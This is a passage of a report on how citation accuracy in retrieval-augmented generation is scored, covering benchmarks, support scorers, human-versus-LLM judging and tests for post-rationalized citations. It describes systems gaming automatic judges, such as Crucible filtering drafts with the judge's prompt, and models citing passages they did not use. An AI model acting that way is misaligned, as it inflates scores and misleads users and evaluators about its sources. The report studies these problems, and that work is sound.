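Other benchmarks mix these choices. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for questions about pictures, evaluates a sentence's sources together, as ALCE does, but gives half credit for partial support, as TREC does. The bridge answer would then have a recall of 2.5/4. For precision, *MAVIS* averages the citation grades within each sentence, then averages over the sentences, so a sentence with ten citations counts the same as a sentence with one. The three cited sentences average 0.5 each. The sentence about visitors has no citations, so the formula would divide by zero. Leaving that sentence out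 gives a precision of 0.5, while counting it as 0 gives 0.375.

### Where one sentence ends

The scores also depend on how the answer is divided into sentences. Suppose the system had written "It is 500 meters long" with a citation to passage 3, and then "It carries eight lanes" with a citation to passage 4. The facts and sources are the same, but the answer now has five sentences. ALCE recall rises from 2/4 to 3/5. Under the TREC formulas, recall rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and precision from 0.67 to 0.875, because passages 3 and 4 now each fully support the sentence that cites them. Under the RAGTIME rule, two of the five sentences now pass.

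Joining sentences can also raise recall. If the system adds "and visitors can climb its arch" to the sentence about the London firm, the answer has three sentences, all with citations. Recall rises to 2/3 under both ALCE and TREC, although the system has found no evidence about visitors.

Scoring single claims avoids part of this problem. According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, ALiiCE splits each sentence into claims based on its grammatical structure, then computes recall and precision for each claim. This also shortens the text the entailment model reads. When a sentence cites several long passages, the joined text can exceed the model's input limit, and truncation may remove the evidence. But someone still has to decide what counts as a single claim. "A London firm designed it for £90,000" could be two claims (the designer and the fee) or three (the firm's location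 as well).

### Right answers with the wrong source

Citation recall and precision don't depend on whether the answer is right. A few benchmarks therefore give a point only if both the answer and its source are correct. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to PDFs. Its 1,897 questions draw on 711 documents averaging 40.6 pages. A model receives images of the pages and must return an answer and the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure it relies on.

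Ma and colleagues identified the evidence by having a program hide one element at a time and ask a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer, the hidden element counted as crucial. They also discarded questions that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, could answer without any document.

Three grades go into the score. An LLM judge rates the answer from 0 to 5 (Ans) and rates how well the cited regions support it, also from 0 to 5 (Rel). Recall (Rec) is the share of crucial elements that the model located. A cited box matches an element if their overlap is at least half of the area that the two cover together. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) is then:

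$$\text{SAA} = 1 \text{ if } \text{Ans} \ge 4 \text{ and } (\text{Rel} \ge 4 \text{ or } \text{Rec} \ge 0.6), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A document may state a fact in more than one place, so the "or" lets a model earn the point by citing a good passage outside the crucial evidence. GPT-5.4 located only 31.0 percent of the crucial elements but passed on 59.0 percent of the questions, so some of those passes must depend on the judge's opinion of the cited regions.

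Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Average answer grade (out of 100) | Crucial elements located (%) | SAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
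| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. GPT-5.4 gave the best answers but came third on SAA. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview but passed less than a quarter as often.

Subtracting the SAA column from the answer column does not give the share of right answers with wrong sources, because the answer column is an average grade and SAA is a pass rate. A model whose answers all earned 3 out of 5 would have an average grade of 60 and an SAA of 0, even with perfect citations. Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Depending on the model, wrong pages and wrong elements made up 34.8 to 51.7 percent of them, badly drawn boxes made up 1 to 5 percent, and wrong answers made up the rest, roughly half.

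A later paper, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), measures the gap directly as the fraction of correct answers that don't cite appropriate evidence. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and cites good evidence for 60 of those, its SAA is 60 percent and this fraction is 25 percent (20 of 80). A weaker model that answers 40 correctly and cites good evidence for 30 has an SAA of 30 percent but the same fraction. Readers can use the fraction to judge how far to trust the citations on a correct answer, while SAA also depends on how often the model is correct.

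Many errors are much more serious than a misplaced box. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page in more than 87 percent of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58 percent. Finding the right place also seems to improve the answer. On questions with one relevant document among several, Qwen3-VL-8B's average answer grade rose from 53.3 to 66.7 when Ma and colleagues supplied only that document.

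### Whether the answer cites the right documents

A system that cites one minor document accurately and ignores the important ones can still have excellent precision. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, therefore reports a score called trustworthy coverage, which the paper credits to earlier work by Guan. If $C$ is the set of documents the answer cites and $G$ the set of gold documents:

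$$\text{trustworthy coverage} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{cited claims}} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Chaganti calls the first factor "cited claim faithfulness", and it measures what this report calls citation correctness. The second factor is the share of gold documents that the answer cites. This is also called citation recall, although ALCE uses that name for something else.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 2025 model that is small enough to run on a laptop and has newer successors. In each of the 63 tasks, the model had to write a short report on the question of a recent research paper. The gold documents were the works in that paper's reference list, 17.7 on average. In one condition the model received these documents, and in the other it received whatever a search program found. Chaganti also varied how many characters of each document the model saw.

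| Papers supplied | Characters per paper | Supported share of cited claims | Gold papers cited | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Found by search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Gold | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |

With 400-character extracts, the model scored higher on support when given the search results and higher on coverage when given the gold papers. Longer extracts made the citations more accurate in both conditions but did not help the model cite more of the gold papers.

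The second factor is itself a product of two shares, which shows where a system loses its sources. With $R$ for the documents that the search found:

$$\frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|R \cap G|}$$

The first share measures the search and the second measures the model. In this experiment, the search found fewer than half of the gold papers and the model cited most of those, so improving the search would have helped more than improving the model.

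Trustworthy coverage depends on a reference list that reflects one team's choices, and a paper outside the list may support a claim just as well. The score also excludes sentences without citations, which made up 51 to 64 percent of the reports. Because the score is a product of two factors, anyone using it needs to see both. A system that cites accurately from few of the right sources (0.9 × 0.2) gets the same score as one that cites most of them but misreports what they contain (0.2 × 0.9).

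### Groundedness scores that ignore citations

Some widely used scores leave out the markers altogether. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, includes a score called faithfulness, which measures groundedness in the sense used here. A language model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against all the retrieved text:

$$\text{RAGAS faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

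The bridge answer makes six claims: the date, the length, the lanes, the firm, the fee and the arch. The five passages support four of them, so the score is 4/6. If the search had also returned a sixth passage about climbing the arch, the score would be 5/6, even though the answer doesn't cite that passage. The score helps find invented content, but it doesn't measure whether the cited passage contains the claim. Developers run RAGAS on their own systems and documents, so there is no single ranking of models.

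FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, ranks models by whether their answers stay within a supplied document or bring in outside knowledge. An answer that doesn't address the request fails, however well grounded it is. According to The Decoder, even Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which both now have successors, did not come close to reliable scores.

An answer with no citations can be fully grounded in the retrieved documents and still have a citation recall of zero, so a system can do well on groundedness tests and badly on citation tests. Neither kind of test detects post-rationalization, in which a model produces a claim without relying on a document and then cites that document for it, because both tests check only whether the text supports the claim.

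### High scores from poor citations

Citations for trivial statements can raise an average score. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. It answers that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months, with two citations after "novel" and three after the title, but none after "three months", the only part the user asked about. If a scorer checks each citation against the phrase it follows and all five hold up, precision is 100 percent. If the system had added a wrong citation for the three months, precision would still be 83 percent. ALCE is less affected by this problem because it tests the whole sentence, including the three months, against all the cited passages.

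A system can score well on almost any citation metric by copying its sources. Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer, citing itself, and then used only its first two sentences. Both versions got nearly perfect citation scores. In their benchmark, ALCE, the full copy loses points on a separate fluency score because it is much longer than a human answer, and the two-sentence version loses points because it misses most of the expected information.

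Something similar may have happened at TREC in 2025. A submission named "no-llm-refined" had the highest support of any run, with a weighted precision and recall of 0.84. Its name suggests that it assembled its answers from the passages without a language model. NIST assessors also checked answers for the facts that a good answer must include. Of the 20 runs they graded entirely by hand, this one included the smallest share of those facts, 6 percent. The run that included the largest share, 39 percent, had a support score of 0.36.

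High support does not always come with low coverage. A run called "nugget-generation" had a support score of 0.78 and included 38 percent of the essential facts. By the same partly automatic count, no-llm-refined included 12 percent and the best runs 50 percent. Still, no-llm-refined shows why Upadhyay and colleagues report support and content separately, and why a high citation score means little without a measure of what the answer covers.

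A system can also use the scorer to choose among candidate answers. Gao and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On the ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall from 75.3 to 83.9 percent according to the entailment model, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 percent according to human raters, so about half of the apparent gain was real. Most of the gain was real on the "how" and "why" questions, where recall rose 10.2 points by the automatic score and 8.9 points by the human one.

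In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Crucible, a system built on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024. Crucible checks each draft sentence with the same prompt that an LLM judge will later use to grade its citation, and drops the sentences that fail. In the RAGTIME track, this raised its automatic citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and different versions of the system all ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In the TREC RAG track, human assessors gave versions of it weighted precisions from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks had different questions and scoring rules, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the automatic scores were so close to the maximum that they barely distinguished one version from another.

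In a more extreme test, Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the list of facts that the judge would check for. Crucible then scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including coverage of those facts. They regard these results as artifacts, but still recommend that future systems adopt the filter. When they compared two reports by hand, one member of the team found the filtered citations more trustworthy. They advise against publishing the judge's prompts and the expected facts, because developers can tune their systems to them without meaning to cheat.

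## How reliably people and models judge support

Every citation score is based on many judgments about whether a passage supports a sentence. People, language models and much simpler programs can all make these judgments, and they often disagree.

### From word counts to human assessors

Suppose an answer contains the claim "The bridge opened in 1932". One passage reads "The bridge closed in 1932", and another reads "Traffic first crossed it in 1932", where "it" refers to the same bridge. Only the second passage supports the claim.

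The simplest scorer counts shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The claim and the passage about the closing share four of six words, for a score of 0.67. The claim and the passage about traffic share two of nine, for a score of 0.22. The scorer therefore ranks the wrong passage higher.

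Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning rather than spelling. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, as a retriever does, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score can reflect that "first crossed" and "opened" are related, but a passage about the closing of the same bridge can also score high because its topic is so similar. BERTScore instead computes a vector for each word in its context, matches each word of the claim with the most similar word in the passage, and averages the similarities.

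An entailment model reads the passage and the claim together and estimates the probability that the claim follows, so it should be able to tell "opened" from "closed". Many such models accept only short texts. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. SummaC splits both texts into sentences, scores every pair and combines the results. AutoAIS, a model with 11 billion parameters, outputs "1" or "0", and its probability for "1" is the score. MiniCheck, from 2024, was built specifically to test claims against documents and can read about 2,000 tokens at once.

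At TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well a cited passage supported a sentence, one pair at a time. In the prompt, they warned that fluent text can hide slight errors, suggested the "according to" test, and asked for a label of full, partial or no support without an explanation. NIST trained human assessors to choose among the same three labels.

### The best scorer changes with the data

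*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. The main test used 1,610 examples from AttributionBench, a 2024 collection of human judgments on whether the cited evidence supports a sentence. The examples come from four datasets: AttributedQA (short factual claims), LFQA (long answers), Stanford-GenSearch (answers from AI search engines) and ExpertQA (answers to specialist questions).

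The audit measures each scorer by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one supported and one unsupported claim at random, and let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be their scores. Then:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Given one supported and one unsupported claim, a scorer with an AUROC of 0.90 ranks the supported one higher about nine times in ten, while guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A yes-or-no judgment also requires a cutoff, and AUROC doesn't show whether a cutoff chosen on one dataset will work on another.

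The table gives results for six of the eight scorers and for an LLM judge that Ding and colleagues tested on a smaller sample. It omits another embedding model and a scorer that combines embeddings with word overlap.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 |
| Embedding similarity (MPNet) | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 |
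| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 |
| Entailment model trained on MNLI | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 |
| Entailment model trained on FEVER | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.794 | 0.731 |
| *Average length of evidence (words)* | *103* | *321* | *82* | *174* |

Of the eight scorers, the entailment model trained on MNLI, a general set of sentence pairs, is the best on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore is the best. Between the two datasets, 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers swap order. This gives a Kendall's tau of −0.64, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

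Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the model's failure on LFQA. Long evidence is a plausible cause, since an LFQA claim comes with about 14 sentences of it and the model may fail to combine them. But doubling the model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens made no difference, and among examples with evidence of similar length (89 to 180 words), the model still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Long answers alone don't explain the failure either, because the same model came first, with 0.800, on HAGRID, a separate set of long answers with short quoted evidence. An entailment model trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, reached 0.720 on LFQA, so the problem isn't common to all entailment models.

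MiniCheck had the highest average of the eight scorers, 0.774, though it was not the best on any of the four datasets. Using it on all four would lose an average of 0.044 compared with picking the best scorer for each dataset. The average loss was much larger, 0.172, when Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth. For AttributedQA, this rule selects BERTScore, which gets 0.692, over the MNLI model, which gets 0.904.

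The pattern held on eight other datasets, with 7,336 pairs of claims and documents. Four scorers each ranked first on at least one dataset. MiniCheck ranked first on four, but its developers assembled this collection. The MNLI model's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946 across the datasets.

Claude Opus 4.8, which now has successors, scored above chance on all four datasets and did clearly better than the rest on ExpertQA. It also cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers, and its scores can vary between runs. The comparison isn't quite even, because the judge was run on 120 examples per dataset and 72 of the 480 produced no usable score. Counting those as 0.50 lowers its results by about two to three points but leaves them well above chance on every dataset. The program also cut the evidence off at 1,500 characters, which would remove the end of a typical LFQA passage, so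 the judge might do better there with the full text.

The audit tests single verdicts in English and treats the human labels as correct. It does not test whether a different scorer would change which RAG system ranks highest.

### Partial support

The audit computes AUROC over two classes, so it cannot show how scorers treat a passage that supports only part of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe an answer that says the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but not the one about location.

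One study tested seven scorers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. Human assessors had found full support in 6,616 pairs, partial support in 1,445 and none in 4,620. AutoAIS and BERTScore were about equally good at separating full support from none, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92. AutoAIS was better at separating full from partial support (0.82 versus 0.76), while BERTScore was better at separating partial support from none (0.80 versus 0.74). A plausible reason is that an entailment model like AutoAIS gives a low score as soon as one detail is missing, whereas BERTScore gives credit for any overlap between the two texts.

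Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, divide unsupported citations further. Their benchmark, CAQA, has 161,174 examples in which the evidence is supportive, partially supportive (it lacks a fact needed for the answer), contradictory (it leads to a different answer) or irrelevant. For example, a citation is partially supportive if the answer names Heath Ledger as the actor who plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You* but the citation shows only that Ledger stars in the film.

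A program builds the examples from Freebase, a database of facts such as "film – stars – actor". It collects the facts that lead to an answer and then alters them. Deleting a fact produces partial support, replacing the answer with another name produces a contradiction, and substituting facts about something else makes the evidence irrelevant. ChatGPT then writes up the resulting facts as a citation. The type of change determines the label, so no person has to label the examples.

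GPT-4 was the best of the tested models at recognizing partial support, but its F1 score was only 0.456 without examples in the prompt and 0.520 with them. F1 combines the share of a category's examples that a model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category. For full support, GPT-4 scored 0.771 without examples and 0.794 with them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.049 on partial support without examples. Models usually misclassified partial support as full support. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier and have newer successors.

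Shared keywords seem to be one cause of these errors. When an answer named a video game's soundtrack and the evidence was about one of the game's designers, models often accepted the answer as supported because the game's name appeared in both. GPT-4 also had trouble with chains of facts across several citations, as in the question about the coup in Kinshasa. Without examples, it scored 0.685 when one citation was enough and 0.451 for chains.

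In 200 examples where the citations partially supported the answer, people found support for 58 percent of the individual facts. GPT-4 found support for 84 percent and GPT-3.5-turbo for 93 percent. LLM judges like these would greatly overstate how well the citations support such answers.

Training on CAQA taught models to recognize CAQA's examples more than partial support in general. The trained models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters, scored above 0.90 in every category on CAQA. Hu and colleagues then labeled 215 examples from ALCE with the same four categories, and the trained Vicuna-13B scored 0.38 on them overall and 0.24 on partial support. Further training on a small number of ALCE examples raised these scores to 0.52 and 0.36.

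### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

All these comparisons take human labels as the standard. Thakur and colleagues checked such labels in the TREC 2024 RAG track by having people and GPT-4o judge the same citations, then having someone else review the disagreements.

NIST assessors made 10,907 judgments of 45 submissions on 36 topics. For 22 topics they judged without a label from GPT-4o, and for the other 14 they saw its label and could change it.

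When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both judges assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The label counts give a $p_e$ of 0.34, so an agreement of 0.56 gives a kappa of about 0.33.

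GPT-4o was more lenient. It found no support in 18 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for the assessors. In the most common mismatch reported, GPT-4o judged that a citation gave partial support and the assessor judged that it gave none. This happened in 15.1 percent of all judgments.

Agreement with GPT-4o rose to 72 percent when the assessors could see its label. People have little cause to change a label that looks reasonable, and the topics were also different, so the increase doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more accurate on those topics. The starkest conflicts, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support, made up 5.9 percent of judgments made from scratch and 6.3 percent of those made with the label shown.

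To see which judgments were right, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total. An independent person and Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from 2024, each judged them from scratch.

| Agreement on the disputed pairs | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person and GPT-4o | 51%, kappa 0.29 | 52%, kappa 0.27 |
| Independent person and NIST assessor | 31%, kappa −0.03 | 37%, kappa 0.07 |
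| Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-405B and NIST assessor | kappa −0.20 | kappa −0.06 |

The independent person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. The kappas are low because the sample contains only disputed pairs, on which nobody can agree with both sides, so they don't measure how well people agree in general. If the independent person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessor were right whenever they agreed, then by a rough calculation GPT-4o would have been correct about 78 percent of the time in the part done from scratch, and the assessors about 70 percent. This advantage is modest and depends on one person's opinion. Nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, where both could have made the same mistake.

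Some of the disagreement seems to come from different standards for support. On the disputed pairs, the independent person chose full support half the time, both models chose partial support about half the time, and the assessors chose no support 47 percent of the time.

Other cases were plain mistakes. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, but the assessor judged that it offered no support. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Assessors also occasionally marked a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't contain it, perhaps because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o made different errors. It treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing, overlooked details at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support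 when they only shared a theme with the claim.

When labels like these are the standard, an automatic scorer is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the assessor. A scorer that agrees with the labels 75 percent of the time may therefore be more or less than 75 percent accurate, and small differences between scorers mean little unless several people have judged each pair.

Agreement between models does not show that their labels match human judgment. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which both now have successors, label 160 examples from AttributionBench. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). On Stanford-GenSearch, their agreement with each other rose to 0.90, but they still disagreed with the human labels. Either the models share a bias or the human labels there are poor, and the experiment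 does not show which.

### Why rankings hold up better than verdicts

Although GPT-4o and the assessors differed on 44 percent of the judgments made from scratch, they ranked the 45 submissions in much the same order. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, so they ordered about nine in ten pairs of submissions the same way.

Averaging explains much of this. A system that writes eight sentences per answer receives about 175 verdicts over 22 topics. If the two judges typically differ by 0.4 points on a single verdict, in a random direction, their averages differ by about $0.4/\sqrt{175} = 0.03$. The true figure is probably larger because errors within a topic tend to be correlated, but the submissions' scores were spread much more widely, from about 0.1 to 0.79. GPT-4o's leniency affects the ranking even less. It scored most systems higher than the assessors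 did, often by around 0.1, and adding a similar amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

Neither effect helps much when two systems are close. The assessors gave a submission called "neurag" a weighted precision of 0.644 and the related "neuragfix" 0.569, while GPT-4o gave them 0.735 and 0.737. A developer relying on GPT-4o would have concluded that the change made no difference, although the assessors found a clear loss.

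Averaging more verdicts also won't correct for a judge that is more lenient toward some systems than others. The 2025 tracks contain several such cases.

### People and models at TREC 2025

For the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues had NIST assessors and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, judge support on 17 topics. They report a high rank correlation between the two and call the model a reliable substitute for the assessors when comparing whole systems.

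RAGTIME asked for reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie and colleagues compared human judgments with those of Auto-ARGUE, a program that used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, as its judge. Both scored reports of up to 2,000 characters. Kendall's tau between their rankings of systems on support was 0.66, so the rankings disagreed on the order of roughly one pair of systems in six. Longer reports, of up to 10,000 characters, got only automatic scores because human assessment would have cost too much.

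The RAG scores below are weighted precision, which gives half credit for partial support. The RAGTIME scores are the share of sentences that met RAGTIME's stricter rule.

| Track | System | Human assessors | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG 2025 | no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| RAG 2025 | cru-ablR | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RAG 2025 | nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| RAG 2025 | lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 |
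| RAG 2025 | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| RAGTIME | cru-ablR-PlaidX- | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| RAGTIME | extractive_rag | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| RAGTIME | las_ag_round_robin | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The model judges were again more lenient than the assessors, but the gap varied by system. GPT-OSS-120B scored nugget-generation 0.04 higher than the assessors did and lg_nt_q4d12l3_c 0.31 higher, which moved the latter from 17th place to sixth by weighted recall. Systems whose names begin with "cru" are versions of Crucible, which drops draft sentences that fail an LLM judge's test. In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE scored most of these versions above 0.9, but the assessors scored none above 0.64.

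RAGTIME's human scores are also flawed, because some of the labels behind them came from a model. Assessors were supposed to judge 25,032 pairs of sentences and documents, but an error in distributing the work left out 7,961, so GPT-5 Mini, since superseded, labeled those instead. Lawrie and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 pairs that people had judged. The assessors had accepted 81.5 percent of the pairs it marked as supported, and it identified 81.4 percent of all the pairs they had accepted. In a small manual check, the organizers agreed with the assessors about as well as the model did.

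The ranking of systems depends on how the missing labels are counted. Counting them all as "not supported" would hardly change the published order (Kendall's tau of 0.91), but counting them all as "supported" would lower tau to 0.48. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict, so the published support scores may be too low.

They nevertheless write that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The scores from Auto-ARGUE fit that description much better than those from human assessors, who found support for 64 percent of the best system's sentences. RAGTIME's requirement that every cited document support the sentence on its own cannot explain this low figure, because Crucible's short reports cite only about one document per sentence. The missing labels and the lack of credit for partial support may explain some of it. In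 the RAG track, which gives half credit for partial support, the best version of Crucible reached 0.81.

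## Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a perfectly accurate support score would not show whether a model used the passage it cites. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. A support score cannot test the causal condition, because the score is the same whether the model took the claim from the passage or recalled it and added the citation afterwards. To test for a causal effect, a researcher has to change the model's input, run the model again and compare the outputs.

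Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its claim or base it on something else, such as another document or its parametric knowledge. If someone adds irrelevant text, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They tested only the second prediction, because an answer that stays the same after an alteration could mean either that the model never used the document or that it switched to another basis.

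### Planting words in another passage

The planting test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere released in 2024 for answering questions from documents and has since replaced. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, and received five Wikipedia passages with each one.

Wallat and colleagues asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and it answered "Carl Weathers", citing documents 1 and 2. They then appended "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added the passage to the context and asked again. The model gave the same answer and citations but also cited the Nixon passage. That passage does not connect Weathers with the film, so the model probably cited it only because it contained his name.

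They planted words in three kinds of passages:

| Passage that received the words | Test cases | Original words reappeared in the answer | Planted passage cited | Share cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else in the answer | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

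The last column excludes cases where the new answer no longer contained the original words. As shares of all test cases, the figures are 9, 39 and 35 percent. The planted passage also counts if the model only added it to the original citations, as it did with the Nixon passage. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so an extra one was not unusual.

In the experiment, the model cited one particular kind of doctored passage 57 percent of the time. The paper's abstract states that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment does not show what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

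### Repeating the test with a control

A model might have cited the doctored passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore ran the test with and without them and subtracted:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that now has successors. The prompt told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence in the answer, a program took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of another passage. The model then answered again, and the program found the new sentence that best matched the original and checked which passage it cited.

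In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

| Dataset | Attributable rate, retrieved but uncited passage | 95% interval | Attributable rate, passage from another question |
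|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8 | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0 | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2 | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9 | 2.1% |

RAGTruth consists of web text and has longer answers than the other three datasets, which use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains its low rate, but the result shows that a figure from one dataset does not describe a model in general.

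For retrieved but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by construction, because without the planted words the model receives its original prompt and gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. For passages from other questions, Khan and Bhuyan measured the control rate and found 17 citations in 7,625 runs across four models. The control does not show whether four unrelated words at the end of a passage would also make the model cite it.

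The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for something else. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages in 100 percent of cases without planted words, because this version of the test selects passages that the answer already cites. Planting words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, to between 79 and 90 percent. Without the control, that rate would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

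This casts doubt on the 55 percent for Command R+ but does not refute it, because Wallat and colleagues set out to count only citations for the same statement, rather than citations anywhere in the answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the matching sentence, the control rate fell to almost zero, and planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Only RAGTruth, at 10.6 points, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

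The 14.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions is also not directly comparable with the 57 percent for Command R+, so it doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B cites more faithfully. Qwen2.5-7B could give only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original source, while for Command R+ it only had to be added to the list of citations. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those in which the planted words did not reappear in the answer. Command R+ is about 15 times larger than Qwen2.5-7B, and the two studies chose the uncited passages differently.

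### Could the planted words make the passage a real source?

If the planted words state the claim, the passage is now a source for it, and a model that cites the passage is following its instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and write that they did not check any flagged cases by hand. The four planted words "Heath Ledger plays the" name neither the role nor the film, but four words from a shorter sentence could contain most of a claim.

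Wallat and colleagues tested the objection in the published version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). When Command R+ had cited a planted passage, they gave the model that passage alone. It produced the original statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when it received documents it had originally cited. Most planted passages were therefore not enough for the model to produce the statement.

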